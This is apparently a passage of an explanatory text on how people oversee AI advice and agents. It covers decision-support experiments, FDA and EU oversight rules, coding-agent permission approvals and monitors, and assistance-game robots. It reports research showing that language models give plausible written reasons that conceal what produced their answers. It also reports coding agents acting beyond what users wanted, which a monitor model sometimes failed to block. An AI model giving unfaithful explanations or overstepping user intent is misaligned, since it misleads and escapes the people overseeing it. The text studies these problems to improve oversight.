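An average can hide large differences between people. In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one measure, but seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight, and a follow-up found that assistance helped some clinicians and harmed others.

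Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) built Modiste, a program that learns which form of support helps each person, and described it in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*. For each new case, Modiste either shows the person some support, such as an AI's answer or a summary of other people's answers, or shows her nothing. She then answers, and the program records whether she was right. The more successful version of Modiste uses the most similar earlier cases to estimate how often she makes mistakes with each option. It usually picks the option with the lowest estimated error rate, but sometimes tries one it has less data on.

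Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste on 80 people. Thirty of them identified animals in 100 pictures, most of them deliberately blurred. The researchers arranged for a simulated AI to be right about deer and cats, and for other people's answers to be useful for horses and frogs. Modiste learned this well enough that, in the last ten pictures, its users made significantly fewer mistakes than people who always got the same support. They also did better than people whose support followed a majority rule learned from earlier participants. This shows that the program can find a strong pattern within 100 decisions, though only five people used each version.

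The other 50 answered 60 quiz questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from an early OpenAI language model. On average, people using Modiste did better than people with no support but no better than people who always saw the model's answers, because those answers helped most participants on most topics. Modiste did learn to hide the answers from some people who were good at mathematics, the one subject in which the model was weak. With a current model, hiding the answer would probably help on even fewer questions.

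Unlike the wildfire players, Modiste's users can give any answer they like, but they can't ask to see advice that the program has withheld. Modiste also needs feedback on the right answer soon after each decision. A quiz can supply this at once, but clinicians may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was correct, and often never find out.

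## Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Modiste withholds harmful advice. Regulators in the US and the European Union instead rely on a trained person to see the advice and the reasons for it, and to reject the advice if the reasons are poor. Experiments suggest that this safeguard works less well than regulators assume.

### What the rules assume

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients can count as one. In 2016, Congress exempted some of this software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its current guidance on the exemption, explains the four conditions a program must meet. The last is that the developer intends health professionals to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement.

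The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by describing in plain language how the program reaches its recommendations, what data they built it on, and how it performed in validation studies. The program should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or corrupted data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review this information. A program that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble in the next 24 hours therefore remains a regulated device, while one that makes a longer-term prediction from the same data may not face enforcement.

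The FDA warns that automation bias gets worse under time pressure, citing a single conference paper from 2004. But its recommendations mostly concern what the doctor can see and how long she has to look at it. It says developers may "in some cases" need to test usability, but it does not generally expect them to show that doctors who have all this information reject wrong recommendations.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Developers must enable the people overseeing a system to "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much, though being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily remove it. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends set procedures for overriding the system and dashboards that explain its output.

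These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules. The later date probably applies to most diagnostic software, which the EU regulates as medical devices.

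A brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, points out that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers of AI output. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an argument by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that clinicians overseeing an AI need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. In most of the experiments below, participants had the last three and still accepted a lot of wrong advice.

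### Five kinds of explanation

"Explanation" covers several different things. Suppose the travel app suggests the art museum again. It could justify this in any of these ways:

| Kind of explanation | What the traveller might read |
|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered | Past trips counted for 60% of this suggestion, distance for 30% and price for 10% |
| A written reason | The museum has a good collection and is ten minutes away |
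| Why this and not that | The coastal walk takes five hours and the museum takes two |
| Evidence without a recommendation | For the museum: it is close and cheap. Against: it is crowded on Saturdays |
| The goal the app believes she has | You care more about art than about being outdoors |

Written explanations are now the most common kind because language models produce them so easily, but they can be misleading. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) pushed models towards particular answers, for example by making "A" the correct option in every worked example. The models often followed the pattern and then gave a plausible reason that did not mention it, so a reader who checked the reason would not be checking what produced the answer.

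Tim Miller proposed the fourth kind in 2023. The person chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the program shows the evidence for and against it without recommending anything. In experiments reported in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI with this method than when they were given a recommendation. They also ignored the AI slightly more often when it was right.

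Only the last kind lets the traveller correct a mistake about her goal. If the app wrongly ranks art above the outdoors for her, everything in the first four rows can still be true, because the museum really is close and cheap. She knows she doesn't want to go but can't tell which of the app's assumptions is wrong, so she can only refuse.

The app may learn very little from a refusal. In the earlier example with four possible travellers, a refusal lowered the app's belief in "art" only from 0.50 to 0.37. If the app instead states its belief and the traveller replies that she prefers the outdoors, the belief drops to 0.05, assuming such corrections are right 95% of the time.

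An explanation of why the app chose the museum over the walk could help in the same way if it mentioned her taste for art, but it would then include the goal. A stated goal helps only as far as the model can represent what she wants. The traveller whose knee hurts could point out that the app's list leaves out walking distance, but the app would have no way to use her correction.

Few studies have tested explanations that show what the system believes the person's goal is. In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), Yuan, Gao and colleagues had people command a team of simulated scout robots that had not been told how much the person valued different goals, such as saving time or exploring more of the map. The robots proposed moves, gave explanations, and updated their estimates of these values when the person accepted or rejected a proposal. People and robots reached a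 shared understanding of the priorities during the game. This is encouraging, but the study did not isolate whether seeing the believed goal helps people reject wrong suggestions, and no large experiment seems to have compared this kind of explanation with others on that question. Such explanations might have helped MeetMate's users, who had to guess which constraints the program had recorded.

In medicine, a program's advice is usually wrong because of a factual error rather than a mistake about the goal. Most research on explanations concerns tasks with this kind of error.

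### Persuading people and helping them check

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked about 1,600 crowd workers either to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the workers. Some workers saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a written reason. Workers were more accurate with the AI's help, but explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Explanations made workers more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

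Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. If an explanation raises people's acceptance of the right answers from 85% to 92%, they make 5.6 more correct decisions. If it also raises their acceptance of the wrong answers from 40% to 68%, they make 5.6 more wrong decisions, and the two effects cancel out.

If the explanation instead raised both rates by ten points, the person would gain eight correct decisions and lose two, so she would be more accurate overall but worse at rejecting wrong advice. A study that reports only overall accuracy can therefore make an explanation seem to help people reject wrong advice when it only persuades them to agree with an AI that is usually right.

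Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice, or before they can accept it. Psychologists call this *cognitive forcing*, and it comes from attempts to reduce doctors' errors. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrate for a similar one with less. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and some of the suggestions were wrong. One version made people decide before seeing the suggestion and then let them revise their answer, another made them wait for the suggestion, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button.

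Taken together, these versions significantly reduced overreliance compared with just showing the suggestion and its explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the versions that reduced it most. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need it least.

Cognitive forcing had mixed results even before it was used with AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial with medical students in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors.

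In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argued that people often overrely on AI because they choose not to spend effort checking its answers. In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard, an explanation that made the AI's answer easy to check reduced overreliance. Explanations that took more effort to understand helped less. Paying people more for correct answers also made them less likely to accept the AI's wrong ones.

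### When a check is worth making

This *cost-benefit account* fits in one line. A person has reason to check a suggestion if

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

where *p* is the chance she thinks the suggestion is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, *L* is what the mistake would cost her, and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose one in 20 of MeetMate's suggestions is wrong, a check catches 80% of mistakes, and a badly timed meeting wastes 30 minutes of the organiser's time. A check saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 minutes on average. She will skip a check that takes three minutes but should make one that takes 30 seconds.

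If the program improves so that only one suggestion in 100 is wrong, the expected saving drops to about 14 seconds, and even the short check is no longer worth her time. People will therefore check a better adviser less often and miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes.

*L* is also the loss to the person deciding, as she feels it at the time. If she books a bad meeting for ten colleagues, most of the loss falls on them. A doctor's mistake mainly harms the patient, although professional duty and fear of blame make the doctor feel some of that harm.

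The formula also shows why explanations help in only some experiments. A highlighted route through a maze lowers *c*, because following a route is easier than searching for one. Highlighted words in a review hardly lower it, because she still has to read the review to know whether it is positive. But they may lower her estimate of *p* by making the AI look competent. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that explanations help people make better decisions than the person or the AI would alone only if they help people verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations do not help with this.

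By this test, much of what the FDA recommends would do little to help a doctor with a particular patient. A summary of validation studies shows how often the program is wrong in general, which she needs to know to estimate *p*, but it doesn't make the program's recommendation for that patient easier to check. The patient-specific facts and the warnings about missing data are more useful for that.

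### Doctors who had already answered

The cost-benefit account suggests that people who have already done the checking should keep their own answer when it is right. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were experienced doctors. All of them read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The other half had to listen and give their own answer first, which they could revise after seeing the AI's.

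The AI's accuracy fell from about 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

Participants' final answers were 81.5% correct in the first block, worse than the AI alone, and 58.3% correct in the last block. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected 58.3% of the wrong advice and accepted the rest.

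Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's showed no sign of the benefit that Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. In the last block, people who had committed first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That difference could be due to chance, since it rests on ten recordings and 24 people per group, and the two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment.

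The unaided first answers of the people who committed first provided a baseline, and their accuracy stayed about the same throughout. In the last three blocks, final answers were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than the unaided answers, so people had often worked out the right answer and then given it up.

Cost cannot explain this, because they had already done the work. A better explanation is that they believed the 96% figure. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of recordings and thinks the AI is right about 96%, with mistakes that are independent of hers. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The odds that it is the AI are

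$$\frac{0.96 \times 0.25}{0.04 \times 0.75} = 8$$

or eight to one. Switching to the AI's answer is sensible if the figure is true. If the AI is really right only half the time, the odds are three to one in her favour, and she should keep her answer.

The doctor could have noticed the change from the number of disagreements. She would expect to disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about three recordings in ten, and with one that is always wrong on seven or eight. But the procedure gave her no feedback on who was right, so she could also have concluded that she was getting worse.

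Many participants seem to have done that. Those who committed to an answer first lost confidence in their first answers faster than they lost trust in the AI, even though the accuracy of those answers did not fall. Average trust across both groups dropped only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. After the experiment, six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a change.

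The result conflicts with Buçinca and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Their AI gave reasons, which cognitive forcing was meant to make people think about, while the heart-sound AI gave a one-word answer and a high accuracy figure. Committing to an answer first might have worked better if the AI had given a reason that doctors could check against the recording, such as when it detected a murmur, but this experiment did not test that.

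The setting was also artificial. The participants had no patient to examine, and few real systems drop from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should monitor the AI too, because they can detect shifts across many patients that a doctor can't detect from her own few.

### Doctors who saw the outcomes

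*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which the AI's mistake persisted even though doctors learned immediately whether each patient had recovered. Such feedback ought to make a bad adviser easier to detect.

The doctors, recruited online, treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease called Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels had no bearing on who recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless.

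After the last patient, the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each group on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

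In the first experiment, the drug worked, so the labels did harm by leading doctors to treat the "less sensitive" patients less often. About five more of these 30 patients would have recovered if doctors had treated them as often as the others. In the second experiment, the drug was useless, but doctors gave it to more than half of all patients and thought it worked for both groups.

In the first experiment, their average rating for the "less sensitive" patients was almost exactly right. Their error was in the "highly sensitive" group, and how they treated those patients may help to explain it. To judge a drug, a doctor has to compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. The average doctor left about 13 patients untreated in the less sensitive group. But she followed the label and treated 89% of the highly sensitive group, which left only about three of those 30 patients untreated.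 That was too few to show how many would have recovered anyway, so following the label removed much of the evidence that could have shown it was wrong.

This is a different problem from not looking at the reasons. A plausible-sounding explanation of how the AI had classified the patients might even have made the problem worse. A reason to withhold the drug from some of the highly sensitive patients would have helped, or a running table of recoveries with and without treatment.

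Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have behaved reasonably. With an unknown disease and no other information, it makes sense to place some trust in a classification system, and medical training teaches people to follow protocols. Nobody told the doctors whether the AI had been validated. These reasons could excuse how they treated patients early on, but they are a weaker excuse for rating a useless drug at 67.6 after 60 outcomes. Doctors who thought the AI was more reliable did not treat the two groups more differently. The experiments also never had a human colleague assign the labels, so they do not show that people trust a wrong label more when it comes from an AI.

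In ordinary work with a fairly good AI, the damage may be smaller. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice also overturned some initially correct judgements, at a reported rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although the experts seemed to shift their estimates further towards wrong advice when hurried.

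Those experts had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Without those initial answers, nobody could have counted how often the advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Recording initial answers therefore helps measure overreliance, even if it does nothing to prevent it.

### Approving what a coding agent wants to do

Coding agents put people in a similar position many times an hour, because an agent usually asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. The company warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

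The figure shows that the requests stop few actions, about one in 14. It does not show that users are careless, because most of what a coding agent wants to do is harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful, and two users review them:

| | Safe requests approved (of 950) | Harmful requests approved (of 50) | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 925 | 5 | 93% |
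| User who clicks without reading | 884 | 46 | 93% |

The first user stops 90% of the harmful actions and the second stops 8%, but their overall approval rates are the same. To tell them apart, a developer needs to know how often each user approves harmful actions. Refusals are also hard to interpret, since people turn down safe actions they don't want.

The cost-benefit account gives some reason for concern. Harmful requests are rare, reading a long command takes effort, and a user who doesn't know the command well may not spot the problem even after reading it. Checking is therefore a poor use of her time on most requests, but the harm from a single deleted database could outweigh all the time and effort she saved by skipping checks.

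Anthropic responded by having a second model judge many of the actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's own test, this system failed to block 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. We can't tell from users' overall approval rate of 93% whether the system does better than a person, because that depends on how many of those 52 actions users would have approved.

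People can also supervise an agent without approving each action. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have switched from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This saves effort, but stepping in is too late if the agent has already done something that can't be undone.

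Developers could measure attention directly by occasionally inserting a harmful-looking request that the software would never carry out, and counting how many users approve it. Airports similarly test the staff who watch X-ray screens by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. Users would have to know that such tests happen, and each test would add another request when many users already think they get too many.

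## A block-building robot whose user cannot signal the goal

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that takes turns placing blocks with its user. She can tell it what she wants to build only through the blocks she places, and she cannot refuse its moves the way users of a coding agent can refuse its requests. Under some conditions, the robot will finish the wrong shape whichever block she places. Because the robot acts instead of advising, the example shows what can happen when nobody can reject a mistaken inference.

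### Two players with one goal

The example is an assistance game, a model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out. Only the person knows the goal parameters ω, but she and the robot receive the same reward and together try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \omega)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step *t*, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the robot's moves, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of strategies needs no other record of the past than the current situation and the robot's belief about ω.

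Fern and colleagues' earlier model treated the person as part of the environment. In an assistance game, the person and the robot are both players. She gets more reward when the robot is better informed, so she has a reason to teach it.

### Why the robot's belief has a ceiling

The shape has four blocks, and the person moves first in each round. The robot cannot infer the shape from her first block, because both possible shapes start with it. The robot then puts a block on top, which both shapes need. After that, the wide shape needs two blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. She places one of these blocks and the robot places the other. Each correct block adds 1 to the score and each wrong block subtracts 1.

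Suppose she wants the wide shape. Her only efficient move is to place a block at the side. But someone who wanted the tall shape could place a block there too, since the order doesn't matter. If the robot assumes a perfectly consistent person, the probability of a side block is 1 under the wide goal and ½ under the tall one. With a prior belief *b* in the wide shape, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{wide} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

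The robot places the last block for whichever shape it considers more likely, so it helps her only if its updated belief that she wants the wide shape exceeds ½. That requires 4*b* > 1 + *b*, or *b* > ⅓. At *b* = 0.4, the belief rises to 0.57 and the robot completes the wide shape. At *b* = 0.3, it rises only to 0.46, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape.

She can't avoid this by starting with a block on top. The robot would then be certain that she wanted the tall shape and would add the side block to finish it.

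Assuming a more rational person doesn't remove the ceiling. At *b* = 0.3, a side block raises the belief to 0.43 if the softmax rule's β is 1 and to 0.461 if it is 3, but no value of β can take it past 0.462, because a side block is just as good as a top block for the tall shape. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found something similar in a simulated navigation task, where the robot learned best when it assumed a moderately consistent person, because many different goals lead a perfectly consistent person to take the same route.

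Lazarski and Fisac also give a more general version. If the true goal has *k* efficient moves, and a single rival goal has *m* efficient moves that include all of them, the ceiling is

$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

In the block example, *k* is 1 and *m* is 2. If *k* equals *m*, the formula returns *b*, so the robot learns nothing, as in the first section's example of the robot and the rug.

In this deliberately simple example, the person can't speak or remove blocks. She could protest by placing a block far from the others, but Lazarski and Fisac leave such moves out because they are very unlikely under either goal. They say a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and do nothing.

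### Teaching with moves

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example to show why a person might choose an action for what it teaches a robot. She makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Two staples would be worth the most on their own, at 1.02, but the robot would then infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

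For this to work, the robot has to interpret her move as a message. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, proposed a robot that does so, using models of how people reason about each other. Lazarski and Fisac's version has four levels:

1. A person acts as if she were working alone.
2. A *literal* robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone.
3. A teaching person predicts how a literal robot would react to each move and chooses the move with the best joint result.
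4. A *pragmatic* robot assumes that people teach in this way.

Only the pragmatic robot moves any blocks. The other three are calculations in its program.

Here is what the teaching person would work out at *b* = 0.3, if the literal robot chooses its block by the softmax rule with a β of 1:

| She wants | She places a block | Chance that the literal robot finishes her shape | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
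| Wide | At the side | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Wide | On top | 0 | −0.24 |
| Tall | At the side | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Tall | On top | 0.88 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to place her block on top, because a side block would leave the literal robot unsure, while someone who wants the wide shape still prefers the side. The pragmatic robot can therefore treat a side block as a sign of the wide shape. If the person is perfectly consistent, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to 1 from any starting point above zero.

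This calculation depends on the literal robot's occasional slips. If it never slipped, both moves would give her the same reward whenever *b* was below ⅓, so neither would convey any information.

Lazarski and Fisac checked the result by computing both robots' beliefs for a range of priors and values of β. As β grew, the literal robot's belief levelled off at 2*b*/(1 + *b*) and the pragmatic robot's belief approached 1. The researchers did not test either robot with people.

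How large β has to be depends heavily on the prior. At *b* = 0.3, the pragmatic robot's belief after a side block is 0.49 if β is 1, which is just too low, and 0.93 if β is 5. By the same formulas, it needs a β of about 10 to finish the right shape at *b* = 0.1, and about 270 at *b* = 0.01. With a β of 270, someone who wanted the tall shape would have to notice that a top block was better than a side block by less than a fiftieth of the reward for one block, and no real person chooses that precisely.

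A shared convention would make this precision unnecessary. Lazarski and Fisac compare "side means wide" to two people who might both turn up at noon without having agreed on a time. But then the robot works because the user knows the convention, which is different from assuming that she has worked out the table.

### When one round is enough

In general, the person could go on to reason about the pragmatic robot, the robot about that person, and so on. Lazarski and Fisac prove that the two can stop after one round in games they call *action-separable*, which meet two conditions. First, the best teaching moves for each goal must not be best for any other goal. Second, after one of these moves, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

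The block game meets the conditions. The robot learns the goal from one move, and no pair of strategies could do better. A program can check the conditions and find the strategies in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of moves each player has.

The conditions are strict, though. Since no two goals can share a teaching move, there can't be more goals than moves. A person who can only choose between side and top can signal two shapes but not three. The office-supplies game also fails the conditions, because making one of each lowers her payoff by 0.02. Lazarski and Fisac leave games where one move suits several goals for future work.

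### People who are merely acting

The pragmatic robot assumes that the user means every move to teach it something, which is a problem if she doesn't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk along a path and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. Someone who wanted to teach the robot that grass is fine would walk on it. If she stays on the path, the pragmatic robot concludes that grass is forbidden, though she may not have been trying to teach it anything.

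They prove that in every game with a shared reward, the worst of the four pairings is a pragmatic robot with a person who is merely acting. The argument has three steps:

- With someone who teaches, a pragmatic robot does at least as well as a literal one, because it is the best response to her.
- With a literal robot, someone who teaches does at least as well as someone who merely acts, because she has adapted her moves to that robot.
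- With someone who merely acts, a literal robot does at least as well as a pragmatic one, because it is the best response to her.

The block game shows how much this can matter. Suppose people want the wide shape 30% of the time, both robots know this, and both assume perfect consistency. The pair then finishes the right shape this often:

| | Person who teaches | Person who merely acts |
|---|---|---|
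| Literal robot | 70% | 70% |
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 65% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 70% of the time. The pragmatic robot fails when someone who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side, but it does better overall if more than one person in seven teaches. If people want the wide shape only 10% of the time, the literal robot is right 90% of the time, and the pragmatic robot is right only 55% of the time with people who act without teaching. At least 78% of people would then have to teach for the pragmatic robot to do better.

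Milli and Dragan also used data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or cost two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. In half of the conditions, participants were teaching: the researchers told them that a learner would watch their route and that they would get a bonus for the learner's points. In the other half, participants earned points only for their own moves. Milli and Dragan then had both robots guess the rules from the recorded routes.

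The literal robot was at least as accurate as the pragmatic one even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people in the teaching group fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations, this mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy to 90%, still higher than the literal robot's, so the real participants must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

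Lazarski and Fisac reply that even if the model of the person is wrong, a pragmatic robot responds more to what she does and so gives her more control over the result. This is true of the block game, where she can get either shape from the pragmatic robot but only the tall one from the literal robot at *b* = 0.3. But she benefits from this control only if she knows how to use it. Someone who places a side block without meaning anything by it gets the wide shape by accident.

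The reply is stronger if she uses the robot repeatedly. After one wrong shape, she could learn that a side block means "wide", but nothing she could learn would make the literal robot build the shape she wants. Testing whether people learn this would help settle the dispute. If someone will use the robot only once, Milli and Dragan's advice to interpret people literally seems safer.

### Larger games

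Exact solutions are hard to compute except in small games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) presented an exponentially faster method in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but the number of possible goals still limited it.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) gave up exact solutions in *AssistanceZero* and trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game *Minecraft*. Only the person sees the plan of the house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

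A standard learning method failed because most blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so the assistant learned to place almost none. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a separate tree search uses these predictions to choose a move.

The assistant trained with a simulated person that combined planning with imitation of five real people, who had built houses both alone and with a human helper. It does not use four levels of reasoning about teaching. Assistants trained with a near-perfect simulated builder were the least helpful, which is further evidence against assuming too much rationality in the user.

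In simulation, the assistant built about 26% of the house and saved the person around 65 of her 245 actions. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested it with 16 people. With its help, they needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. Participants liked how the assistant learned from corrections. If they broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others like them. Lazarski and Fisac's builder cannot correct the robot this way, which may matter more than the difference in reasoning.

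Other researchers are applying these ideas to language models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train models to keep several guesses about a person's goal while helping with household tasks, because helping early towards the wrong goal can set the person back. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses an assistance game to decide when an assistant should ask the user what she meant. In its experiments, a language model plays the user and the assistant uses a different model of her, so the test does not assume that the assistant understands her perfectly.

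None of these systems comes with a guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly, with a goal that can change each round. Trying every pair of strategies is infeasible, since there are already 10²⁰ pairs with ten goals and ten moves for each player.

Their algorithms guarantee at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies, minus a shortfall. Over *T* rounds, the shortfall grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, or as $T^{1/2}$ if the two players agree on a code beforehand. Both grow more slowly than *T*, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

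They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than 1 − 1/*e* in every game, unless two classes of problems called RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit applies to the worst case. A pair can do much better in easier games, and the pair in the block game can earn the full reward. The more serious limitation in practice is that the person has to follow an algorithm too. She would have to recalculate a joint strategy from all her past goals, which nobody would do while working.

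### If the robot only suggests

Suppose the robot has to propose where to put its last block and wait for her approval. At *b* = 0.3, the literal robot still makes the wrong inference and proposes putting the block on top. She says no, which leaves only the side, so she gets the wide shape.

Her refusal also gives the robot the evidence that her block could not provide. If she answers correctly 95% of the time, a refusal raises its belief in the wide shape from 0.46 to 0.94. She doesn't need to know any convention or work out how the robot will interpret her. She can also see at once that the proposal is wrong, unlike the doctors who had to judge heart sounds. But if she wanted a third shape that the robot's list left out, she could refuse and the robot would have nothing better to propose.

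In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study when a robot would wait for its user to say yes or no instead of acting at once. They prove that waiting is never worse if the robot wants what the user wants and she always answers correctly. In the block example, acting at once earns an average of 0.08 for the top block, because the robot is right only 54% of the time. Waiting earns 0.54 if the robot adds nothing after a refusal.

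If she sometimes answers wrongly, the robot should wait only if her answers are wrong less often than its own guess. At *b* = 0.3, it should wait if she is wrong less than 46% of the time. But at *b* = 0.01, the literal robot is 98% sure of the tall shape even after her side block, so it would wait only if she were wrong less than 2% of the time. A confident but mistaken robot would therefore be the least likely to ask her, so her right to refuse shouldn't depend on the robot's calculation.

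## Robot arms and cursors for people with paralysis

Many people with severe paralysis can't steer a machine as precisely as the user of the block-building robot, who could put each block exactly where she wanted it. Someone who wants to lift a cup with a robot arm may have only a joystick, a breath-operated switch or a cap that records brain activity, and the arm needs far more instructions than any of these can deliver. In shared control, the machine predicts what the person is reaching for and supplies part of the movement.

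### Too few signals for an arm

To grasp a cup, a robot hand has to reach the right position, which takes three numbers to specify, and the right angle, which takes three more, and then close. A two-axis joystick controls only two of these at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes, for example from moving the hand to tilting it. Switching takes concentration, and some people find the mode button hard to press.

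*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a survey, lists other input devices, including sip-and-puff switches, head tilts, eye trackers and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn brain activity into commands. Users need a lot of training before electrodes on the skin or scalp become reliable, and even then the signals carry little information. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2020) adds that most devices that don't rely on muscles produce only discrete commands. An eye tracker shows where someone is looking but not how the hand should approach the object, and people look at many things they don't want.

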